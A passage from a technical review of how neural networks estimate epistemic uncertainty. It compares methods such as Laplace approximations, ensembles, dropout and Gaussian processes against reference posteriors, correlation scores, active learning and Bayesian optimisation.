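The difference between SNGP and deep kernel learning suggested that limiting collapse might help other networks. Wizgall and colleagues therefore added spectral normalisation to eight neural methods and retuned them. As a control, they retuned the same networks with much stronger weight decay, to test whether any strong regulariser would have the same effect. The table shows the average change in rank correlation on the tasks with balanced coverage and smoothly rising noise.

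| Method | With posterior risk | With posterior variance | With posterior risk, weight decay instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (last layer) | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| FSP-Laplace | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Evidential regression | +0.11 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Dropout | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Spectral normalisation also roughly halved the squared prediction error of the Laplace networks, so part of the gain could have come from better predictions. The paper separates the two effects by measuring how well each network preserved distances, using the rank correlation between input distances and feature distances for the closest quarter of pairs. For both Laplace methods, the networks whose distance preservation improved most also improved most at tracking the posterior variance, even at equal accuracy. Deeper networks preserved distances worse and had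 more to gain. Ensembles and dropout estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between networks or passes, and preserving distances better did not improve their estimates.

Spectral normalisation, which requires retraining the network, is therefore worth trying with a last-layer Laplace approximation. But it made SWAG, which samples weights around the optimiser's path, worse by 0.08.

### When the two uncertainties move together

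A method may fail to separate noise from epistemic uncertainty, so that its two estimates carry the same information. The usual symptom is a high rank correlation between the estimates, often called entanglement. But the true noise variance and epistemic variance are also correlated, because we learn less about the function from noisier measurements. With a prior variance of 1, one measurement with noise variance 0.1 leaves a posterior variance of 0.09 at that input, while one with noise variance 1 leaves 0.5.

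Across the benchmark, the true noise variance and the posterior variance had a rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between each method's estimates of the two was 0.36 for the ensemble, 0.40 for Laplace, 0.42 for FSP-Laplace and 0.50 for dropout, so by this standard the estimates were hardly entangled. The noise variance was less correlated with the posterior risk, at 0.20 to 0.26 for these four methods. Compared with those correlations, all four methods' estimates were more entangled than the truth, by 0.10 to 0.24.

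*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with image data. It uses data sets in which many people labelled each image, so that the distribution of labels can stand in for the true noise. On the best known of these, with about fifty labels per image, the true noise and the true excess error had a correlation of 0.87. A method whose estimates of the two are strongly correlated could therefore be describing the data accurately. The paper adds that current data sets are rarely suitable for testing how well a method separates noise from excess error. On most of them, the true total error and the true excess error rank the images similarly, so a single true score is almost optimal however one weighs total error against excess error.

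Evidential regression does entangle noise with epistemic uncertainty, and its formulas show why. With $T$ for the total variance and $\nu$ for one of the network's four outputs, the noise estimate is $T\nu/(1+\nu)$ and the epistemic estimate is $T/(1+\nu)$. If $T=0.5$, $\nu=1$ splits it into 0.25 and 0.25, and $\nu=4$ into 0.4 and 0.1. Both splits give the same predictive distribution, so the data can't determine which is right. The split instead depends on an extra penalty in the loss, which lowers $\nu$ where errors are large and so makes noise look like epistemic uncertainty. In a version built from boosted trees, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 1.00.

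*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including the shrinking of epistemic uncertainty in large models described earlier, which makes the total uncertainty mostly follow the noise. Low entanglement also doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates. Wizgall and colleagues found that methods ranked differently by excess entanglement than by agreement with the true uncertainties.

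### Red wine and white wine

Many studies evaluate epistemic uncertainty by testing whether it is higher on data unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection). Wizgall and colleagues checked this test against their reference by training on white wines and evaluating on held-out white wines and on red wines with the same 11 chemical measurements. The score is the probability that a random red wine gets a higher epistemic variance than a random white one, so 0.5 is chance level. Red wines lie so far from white ones that a simple distance from the training data scores 0.98. They then repeated the test on a subset in which the red and white wines were equally far from the training data, where distance scores 0.54. The table gives ranks among 19 methods, including two with spectral normalisation.

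| Method | All wines | Place | Matched for distance | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace with spectral normalisation | 0.982 | 1 | 0.580 | 3 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.979 | 2 | 0.566 | 6 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 3 | 0.534 | 11 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 5 | 0.547 | 8 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 8 | 0.666 | 1 |
| FSP-Laplace | 0.950 | 10 | 0.497 | 15 |
| Dropout | 0.937 | 11 | 0.528 | 12 |
| Laplace | 0.933 | 12 | 0.424 | 19 |

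On all wines, the ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking by posterior risk in the main benchmark. After matching, that correlation fell to 0.28, and the correlation with the ranking by posterior variance was about zero.

When a Gaussian process generated the functions, the true posterior variance of the red wines was 1.36 times that of the matched white wines. This ratio was 1.49 for the ensemble, 1.05 for VLGP and 0.85 for SNGP. Among white wines, however, the variances from VLGP and SNGP correlated more strongly with the true variance, at 0.90 and 0.76 after removing the effect of distance, against 0.37 for the ensemble. The ensemble was thus better at detecting unusual combinations of features, while VLGP and SNGP were better at ranking ordinary wines by uncertainty.

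This result comes from one pair of data sets, with only 134 wines of each colour in the matched version, but Paplhám and colleagues found a similar pattern in image data. They ranked 14 methods by how well the epistemic estimate identified inputs with a large excess error, and again by how well it detected out-of-distribution inputs. On the images with fifty labels each, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training images and 0.04 when they were very different. For estimating people's ages from photographs, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. Out-of-distribution detection is therefore a poor substitute for a comparison with a reference covariance.

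### A linear model as the reference

An older framework does without a prior over functions. Schmähling, Martin and Elster (2021) generate outcomes from

$$y = G(x)^\top\gamma + \varepsilon ,$$

where $G(x)$ is a list of fixed nonlinear functions, such as four sine waves, and $\gamma$ holds their unknown coefficients. The network gets only the data. The reference, which they call the anchor model, also uses $G$. It is a Bayesian linear regression with a flat prior on $\gamma$, and its covariance has a closed form:

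$$\Sigma(x,x') = \sigma^2\, G(x)^\top V\, G(x'), \qquad V = \Big(\sum_i G(x_i)G(x_i)^\top\Big)^{-1} .$$

For the straight line, $G(x)=x$ and the squared training inputs sum to 6, so the variance at $x=2$ is $0.25\times4/6=0.167$. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope, it was 0.160.

With the flat prior, a 95% interval contains the function in exactly 95% of repeated data sets, whatever the coefficients are. With the earlier prior, coverage was 91.3% for a slope of 3. The framework can therefore test coverage for one fixed function by drawing new noise and retraining the network many times.

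Schmähling and colleagues also prove that no unbiased prediction can have a smaller average squared error than the anchor's variance. If a network's reported variance is smaller than the anchor's, then either its prediction is biased or the reported variance is smaller than its actual average squared error. This check is limited because weight decay biases nearly every network, and a biased prediction can have a smaller error. In the straight-line example, even the correct posterior variance under the prior is below the anchor's.

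The sine experiment covered three kinds of dropout and three kinds of ensemble with 120 members each, with 50 retrainings for every setting. Inside the training range, the dropout methods fell well short of 95% coverage. As the sine waves got faster, the dropout methods' errors grew but their variances barely changed. Ensembles trained on resampled data, or with inputs altered to raise the loss, had coverage near 95%, rising to almost 100% for fast waves, where their intervals were too wide. Outside the training range, the ensembles still covered the sine waves, but in a second experiment with polynomials in several inputs, every network method covered the truth too rarely.

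The anchor had a smaller uncertainty than every network method in the sine experiment. This doesn't make the networks wrong, because the anchor has only four unknown numbers to estimate, while a network also has to learn the shape of the function. The anchor's variance therefore represents the best possible performance, and a network should be judged by its coverage. The benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues uses a broad prior over functions, so its posterior variance is a realistic target for a network.

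### What a rank correlation leaves out

If a method's variances are four times the correct value everywhere, their rank correlation with the reference is still 1, but the method's intervals are twice as wide as they should be. Using the variances therefore requires two more numbers, both of which can be computed from the stored posterior draws.

The first is a scale ratio, the method's average variance divided by the average posterior variance. The ratio is more informative when computed separately for inputs near the data and for the shell without training data, because an overall ratio near 1 can hide a variance that is too large in one region and too small in the other. A ratio of averages is better than ratios at single inputs, where a small ensemble's variance is very noisy.

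The second is coverage, the share of the posterior draws at each input that fall inside the method's 95% interval for the function. It helps to calculate coverage twice, once with the interval around the method's own prediction and once with the same interval moved to the posterior mean. In the example with the prediction of 4.4, the first calculation gives 83% and the second 95%, so the variance is right and the error is in the prediction. If both figures are low, the variance is too small.

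Heiss and colleagues use a score that depends on the scale of the variances and can be computed without the posterior. They draw 200 functions from a Bayesian neural network with three hidden layers, take a few noise-free values of each as training data, and average the negative log-likelihood of the remaining values. Over many functions, this average approaches a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the exact posterior and the method's distribution, so the exact posterior would have the lowest score. With one input, a Gaussian process scored −1.08, an ensemble −0.38 and dropout −0.34. With two inputs, the ensemble (−0.77) scored better than the Gaussian process (−0.52). Their own method, which trains a second network to output the uncertainty, scored best in both cases. But they multiplied each method's standard deviations by the constant that gave the best score, which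 removes most errors of overall scale.

All of these results depend on the priors. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process favour Gaussian process methods, and a Bayesian network with 50 tanh units and independent Gaussian weights is fairly close to a Gaussian process. Two of the three priors of Wizgall and colleagues therefore favour these methods, although the same three methods also led on functions made of trees. They chose small networks because sampling from the posterior of larger ones takes too much computation, and they note that this may favour smoother functions. All the tasks are tabular, with at most 21 columns, and the networks had at most four residual blocks, so the ranking may not carry over to a large image model.

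Rerunning the procedure on your own network is safer than relying on a published ranking. This involves fitting a Gaussian process to the real training inputs and outcomes, drawing new outcomes from it at the same inputs, and training the network on them with the usual recipe. Repeating this with a second, rougher prior shows whether the conclusion depends on the first. The 1,000 stored draws also give an estimate of the posterior correlation between any two inputs, with a standard error of about 0.03 when the correlation is near zero. None of the scores in this benchmark use that correlation.

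## Testing the correlations, and the decisions that rest on them

The benchmark with simulated outcomes scored the uncertainty at each input separately, so a method could do well on it with every correlation wrong. In the worked Gaussian process example, $f(1)$ and $f(1.5)$ have standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.50 and a correlation of 0.91. A model that draws one random number and multiplies it by the correct standard deviation at each input has the right variances, but all its correlations are 1. A model that draws a separate random number for each input also has the right variances, but all its correlations are 0. The true standard deviation of the rise from $f(1)$ to $f(1.5)$ is 0.27, while the first model gives 0.14 and the second gives 0.81.

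Real networks can make either mistake. A last-layer model with few useful features behaves like the model with one random number. A network that only outputs a variance for each input specifies no correlations, so users tend to treat the errors as independent. Tuning on held-out data doesn't help, because the usual likelihood scores each outcome separately and doesn't depend on correlations.

### Why random test batches hide the problem

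The obvious remedy is the joint log-likelihood, the log of the probability density that a model gives to several outcomes together. For two outcomes with correct means and variances and a true correlation $\rho$ (noise included), a model with the right correlation beats one that assumes independence by an average of

$$-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2).$$

New measurements at 1 and 1.5 have a correlation of 0.69, so modelling the correlation gains 0.32 nats on average. For a correlation of 0.1, which is more typical of two random test rows, the gain is 0.005 nats. Reporting half the true variance at both points loses about 0.31 nats, roughly sixty times the gain at a correlation of 0.1. When correlations are this weak, small errors in the variances can therefore outweigh them, as Wang and colleagues found in practice.

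The gain also varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of $\rho$. The average gain needs about 20 independent pairs to exceed two standard errors when the correlation is 0.69, and about 1,600 when it is 0.1.

### Metacorrelation and the cross-normalised likelihood

Wang and colleagues proposed one score for simulated data and another for real data. The score for simulated data, the metacorrelation, is the Pearson correlation, over many pairs of inputs, between the model's predictive correlations and the true ones. The true correlations can be computed because a known Gaussian process generated the data.

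A model's correlations can be wrong even when its metacorrelation is 1. If it reported exactly half of every true correlation, its metacorrelation would still be 1, but its standard deviation for the rise from $f(1)$ to $f(1.5)$ would be 0.60 instead of 0.27. The average absolute difference between the reported and true correlations shows this error.

Sampling error lowers the score even for a perfect method. If the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs, a five-member ensemble can reach only about 0.51, because its estimates have a standard error of about 0.5. With 100 members the limit is about 0.95.

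On real data the true correlations are unknown. The cross-normalised log-likelihood (XLL) instead removes the influence of the means and variances by giving every model the same ones:

$$\mathrm{XLL} = \log \mathcal N\big(y \mid \mu_{\text{ref}},\; D_{\text{ref}}\, C\, D_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ holds the means of a reference model, $D_{\text{ref}}$ is a diagonal matrix of its standard deviations, and $C$ is the correlation matrix of the model under test.

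In this example, the Gaussian process is the reference. Its variances for new measurements at 1 and 1.5 are 0.504 and 0.349, and both outcomes are one standard deviation above its predictions. Models A and B have the same means as the reference. Model A also has the right correlation, but its variances are four times too large. Model B has the right variances but assumes the two outcomes are independent.

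| Model | Variances | Correlation | Joint log-likelihood | XLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.02 and 1.40 | 0.69 | −2.18 | −1.24 |
| B | 0.50 and 0.35 | 0 | −1.97 | −1.97 |

The ordinary joint likelihood is higher for B, but the XLL is higher for A, which has the better correlation. If one outcome had been above its prediction and the other below, A's XLL would have been −3.87, so the score needs averaging over many batches.

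1. Pick a reference model and compute its means and standard deviations at the test rows.
2. For each test row, form a batch of five from the rows that the reference correlates most strongly with it, whether positively or negatively.
3. Compute every model's XLL on these batches and rank the models.
4. Let each model serve as the reference in turn, and average the ranks.

Wang and colleagues proved that a higher expected XLL means a correlation matrix closer to the true one, provided the reference's means and variances are nearly right. This result is approximate, and its error grows with the batch size and when $C$ is close to singular, which is why the batches are small. The correlations include observation noise, which keeps $C$ from being close to singular but also makes the correlations wrong when the noise estimate is wrong. If a model had the exact epistemic covariance but estimated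 the noise variance as 0.4 instead of 0.1, its correlation between the two measurements would fall from 0.69 to 0.40. All models should therefore use the same noise variance when their epistemic covariances are compared.

### How seven methods ranked

To check the scores against each other, Wang and colleagues drew functions from the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. They averaged results over 50 data sets, each with five training points per input column and a noise variance of 0.01. The XLL ranked methods much as the metacorrelation did, and the choice of reference model had little effect on the ranking.

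They then compared seven methods on eight UCI regression data sets, training on 20% of the rows. The table gives each method's average rank, from 0 (best) to 6 (worst). Its last column comes from an active-learning experiment described below.

| Method | XLL rank | Active-learning rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.82 | 2.0 |
| Deep ensemble, 100 networks | 1.91 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel | 2.02 | 2.6 |
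| Network with a Gaussian process prior on its function | 2.28 | 2.2 |
| Variational, Kronecker-factored covariance | 3.88 | 3.8 |
| Mean-field | 4.36 | 4.3 |
| Dropout | 4.73 | 3.4 |

Dropout came last on correlations even though it did well on the ordinary likelihood of single outcomes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and mean-field inference both approximate the posterior of a Bayesian neural network, and comparing them suggests that the quality of the approximation matters a great deal for correlations.

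The order of the top four is much less certain. On the concrete data their average XLLs lay between −3.336 and −3.344, with standard errors of 0.015, while mean-field inference scored −3.394 and dropout −3.615. Ranking exaggerates the tiny differences among the top four. The ranks also varied between data sets, with dropout second and the Gaussian process fifth on the naval data.

The ensemble's good result also depended on having 100 networks, far more than the five or ten most people train. The study didn't include the Laplace approximation, so its results don't show whether linearised Laplace estimates correlations well. No replication published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this.

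### Testing joint predictions on clustered points

Later work on joint predictions has mostly concerned classification. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, use a bag of coins to explain why joint predictions are hard to test. Each coin has its own unknown probability of heads, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that predicts 50% for every toss, independently, makes the best possible prediction for any single toss, but it never learns from the results which coins are more likely to land heads. A test on random tosses would hardly penalise it, because ten tosses of coins picked at random from 1,000 have only a 4% chance of including the same coin twice.

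Their remedy, dyadic sampling, picks two random inputs and builds a batch of ten by drawing repeatedly from just those two. Because inputs repeat, a model scores better if it uses one outcome to predict the next, and because there are two inputs, it scores worse if it treats all inputs as alike. In a logistic regression test with five or more input columns, dyadic batches of ten could separate the correct model from an uninformed one by at least a factor of two, while random batches of 10,000 points could not.

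Osband and colleagues then tuned seven neural network methods on simulated problems and ten real data sets. After tuning, none was significantly better than an ordinary network at single predictions on the real data, but they differed widely on dyadic batches. Their joint scores on the simulated and real data had a correlation of 0.94. When data were scarce, an ensemble with randomised priors did much better than a standard one. This agrees with the theory of wide ensembles, in which random starting functions alone supply too little variance.

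Laplace approximations did badly in a small test of this kind. Kristiadi and colleagues ran them on seven two-dimensional classification problems from *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for joint predictions. On a scale where guessing scores 1 and lower is better, an ordinary network scored 0.39, an ensemble 0.38, and two versions of Laplace 0.57 and 0.64, with almost identical accuracy. Kristiadi and colleagues found the result surprising and called for further investigation. The Laplace versions used last-layer or Kronecker-factored curvature, so the test doesn't show how the full covariance would do.

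Dyadic sampling needs care with real regression data, which usually have one outcome per input. Repeating that outcome five times would treat a single noise value as five independent ones. With simulated data, every repeat can have fresh noise. In the running example, the averages of five new measurements at 1 and five at 1.5 have a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for single measurements. The average gain from using the right correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.67 nats. For real data, the XLL's batches of strongly correlated rows are the better choice. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes an intermediate option for images, which uses slightly altered copies instead of exact repeats.

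### Choosing measurements for a given target

In active learning, a model chooses which data points to measure next. The simplest rule picks the input with the largest epistemic variance. Transductive active learning starts from targets whose values we want to know, and picks the measurement that says most about them. For a target $u$ and a candidate $x$, the information gained is

$$-\tfrac12\log\left(1-\frac{\Sigma(x,u)^2}{\Sigma(u,u)\,\big(\Sigma(x,x)+\sigma^2\big)}\right).$$

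The choice now depends on the covariance between candidate and target. In the running example, let the target be $f(1)$, with variance 0.404, and the candidates be 1.5 and 4. The largest-variance rule picks 4, where the variance is 0.983, but measuring there lowers the target's variance only to 0.402. The transductive rule picks 1.5, which lowers the target's variance to 0.164. If a network gave correct variances but no correlations, the transductive rule would score both candidates equally.

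To keep differences in predictive accuracy from affecting their active-learning test of covariances, Wang and colleagues made all predictions with one fixed model and changed only the model that chose the measurements. On the simulated data, the likelihood of test outcomes after one round of measurements correlated at 0.76 with the metacorrelation of the model that chose the measurements. The largest-variance rule did no better with accurate variances than with inaccurate ones, partly because it favours points at the edge of the input space.

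On the real data, the models that chose measurements well also tended to have good XLL ranks, as the table shows. A model wasn't necessarily the best at choosing measurements for its own predictions. When a dropout network made the predictions, measurements chosen by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave an average rank of 1.4 on prediction error, compared with 2.5 for those chosen by dropout.

### Choosing the next experiment

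Bayesian optimisation searches for the input with the best outcome when each evaluation is slow or expensive. A surrogate model predicts the outcome and its uncertainty for every input. An acquisition function then picks the next input to evaluate, and the surrogate is updated with the result. Success is usually measured by regret, the difference between the best possible outcome and the best one found so far.

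A popular rule is expected improvement. If the best outcome so far is $b$ and a candidate has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, it equals

$$s\,\big[z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z)\big], \qquad z=\frac{\mu-b}{s},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Suppose $b=1$. A candidate with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.008, and one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 has 0.13, so the rule picks the uncertain one. If the model reported a quarter of that standard deviation, the figure would fall to 0.0004 and the choice would switch.

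This formula contains no correlations, but they matter when the rule picks several inputs at once, because two highly correlated candidates are mostly redundant. They also matter in Thompson sampling, which draws a whole function from the posterior and evaluates the input where that function is highest. A search that uses expected improvement one step at a time tests the surrogate's means and variances, and correlations affect it only indirectly.

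Kristiadi and colleagues compared linearised Laplace with a squared-exponential Gaussian process in Bayesian optimisation, using expected improvement and 20 random starting points. Laplace was competitive or better on two standard two-dimensional test functions. On a third problem, finding a particular handwritten digit among images with 784 pixels, the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search, while Laplace got close within a few evaluations. They attribute the advantage to the accuracy of the network's predictions. All the searches had bounded inputs, as Kristiadi and colleagues recommend for ReLU networks.

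*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) made a broader comparison, with less favourable results. Linearised Laplace did poorly on single-objective synthetic problems, although it improved slightly with the smaller network that Kristiadi and colleagues used. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the best method for finite networks. Gaussian processes did well overall but fell behind on problems with many inputs, where the kernel of an infinitely wide network did best.

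Five-member ensembles were among the weakest methods. Li and colleagues found that with very little data, networks from different random starts end up with similar weights, so the ensemble can be less uncertain when it has less data. Adding members made little difference, but more evaluations helped a lot.

Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training*, got better results than Li and colleagues from last-layer Laplace and ensembles. Laplace and five-member ensembles did well on problems with 12, 25 and 200 inputs, while Gaussian processes remained strong on the classic low-dimensional ones. Laplace was more sensitive to observation noise than their own method, which trains the distribution over the last layer together with the features. They evaluated one point at a time, whereas Li and colleagues often evaluated ten or more,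 so the tests weren't quite the same.

The most recent large comparison, *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 surrogates that combine many approximate evaluations with a few accurate ones. A standard Gaussian process had the lowest regret on two smooth two-dimensional functions, at 0.07 and 0.05, compared with 0.43 and 1.24 for the best network. But on covalent organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, the Gaussian process had a regret of 6.55, compared with 0.41 for the best network.

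However, this success came from the networks' mean predictions, since they evaluated the candidate with the highest one. When Lee and colleagues let one network use its own uncertainty to explore on the same materials problem, its regret rose from 0.88 to 6.13. Calibration did not predict which surrogates would do well.

### What a decision test can and cannot prove

Foldager, Hansen and Jordahn (2023), in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, found that better-calibrated models had lower regret, but the relationship disappeared when they controlled for the type of model, and recalibration generally didn't help. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021) reports that recalibration does help. In its one-dimensional example, an overconfident Gaussian process never explored the region containing the minimum, while the recalibrated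 version found it. Both results are plausible. Wider intervals help a search that is stuck, but many searches fail for other reasons, such as a poor mean or a kernel that doesn't suit the problem.

A good decision outcome is weak evidence that a covariance is accurate, and it is no evidence about overall scale if the decision rule ignores scale. For example, multiplying both the epistemic covariance and the noise variance by ten leaves every value of the transductive criterion unchanged, so an active-learning test using that criterion would miss a tenfold error in their scale.

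A bad outcome is easier to interpret if the test records errors as well as variances. *Object-Flow Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example of an ensemble that chose observations to reduce its own variance. Its largest variance stayed small, but its largest error never fell below 0.96. Such a model can't correct itself, because its variance is low where it is wrong and so it doesn't choose observations there.

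The most direct test combines the means of one model with the uncertainties of another, as Li and colleagues did with surrogate models. On problems with many inputs, combining means from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with uncertainties from a Gaussian process worked best. On problems with few inputs, the Gaussian process did best with its own means and uncertainties.

The same test works for any network with a reference. It compares a search that uses the network's own means and covariance with one that uses the same means and the reference's covariance, each repeated from at least ten different starting sets. If the reference's covariance does clearly better, the network's covariance is hurting the decisions. If the results are the same, either covariance is good enough for that task, possibly because the task barely depends on it. A further run that ignores uncertainty and always picks the highest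 mean shows whether that is the reason.
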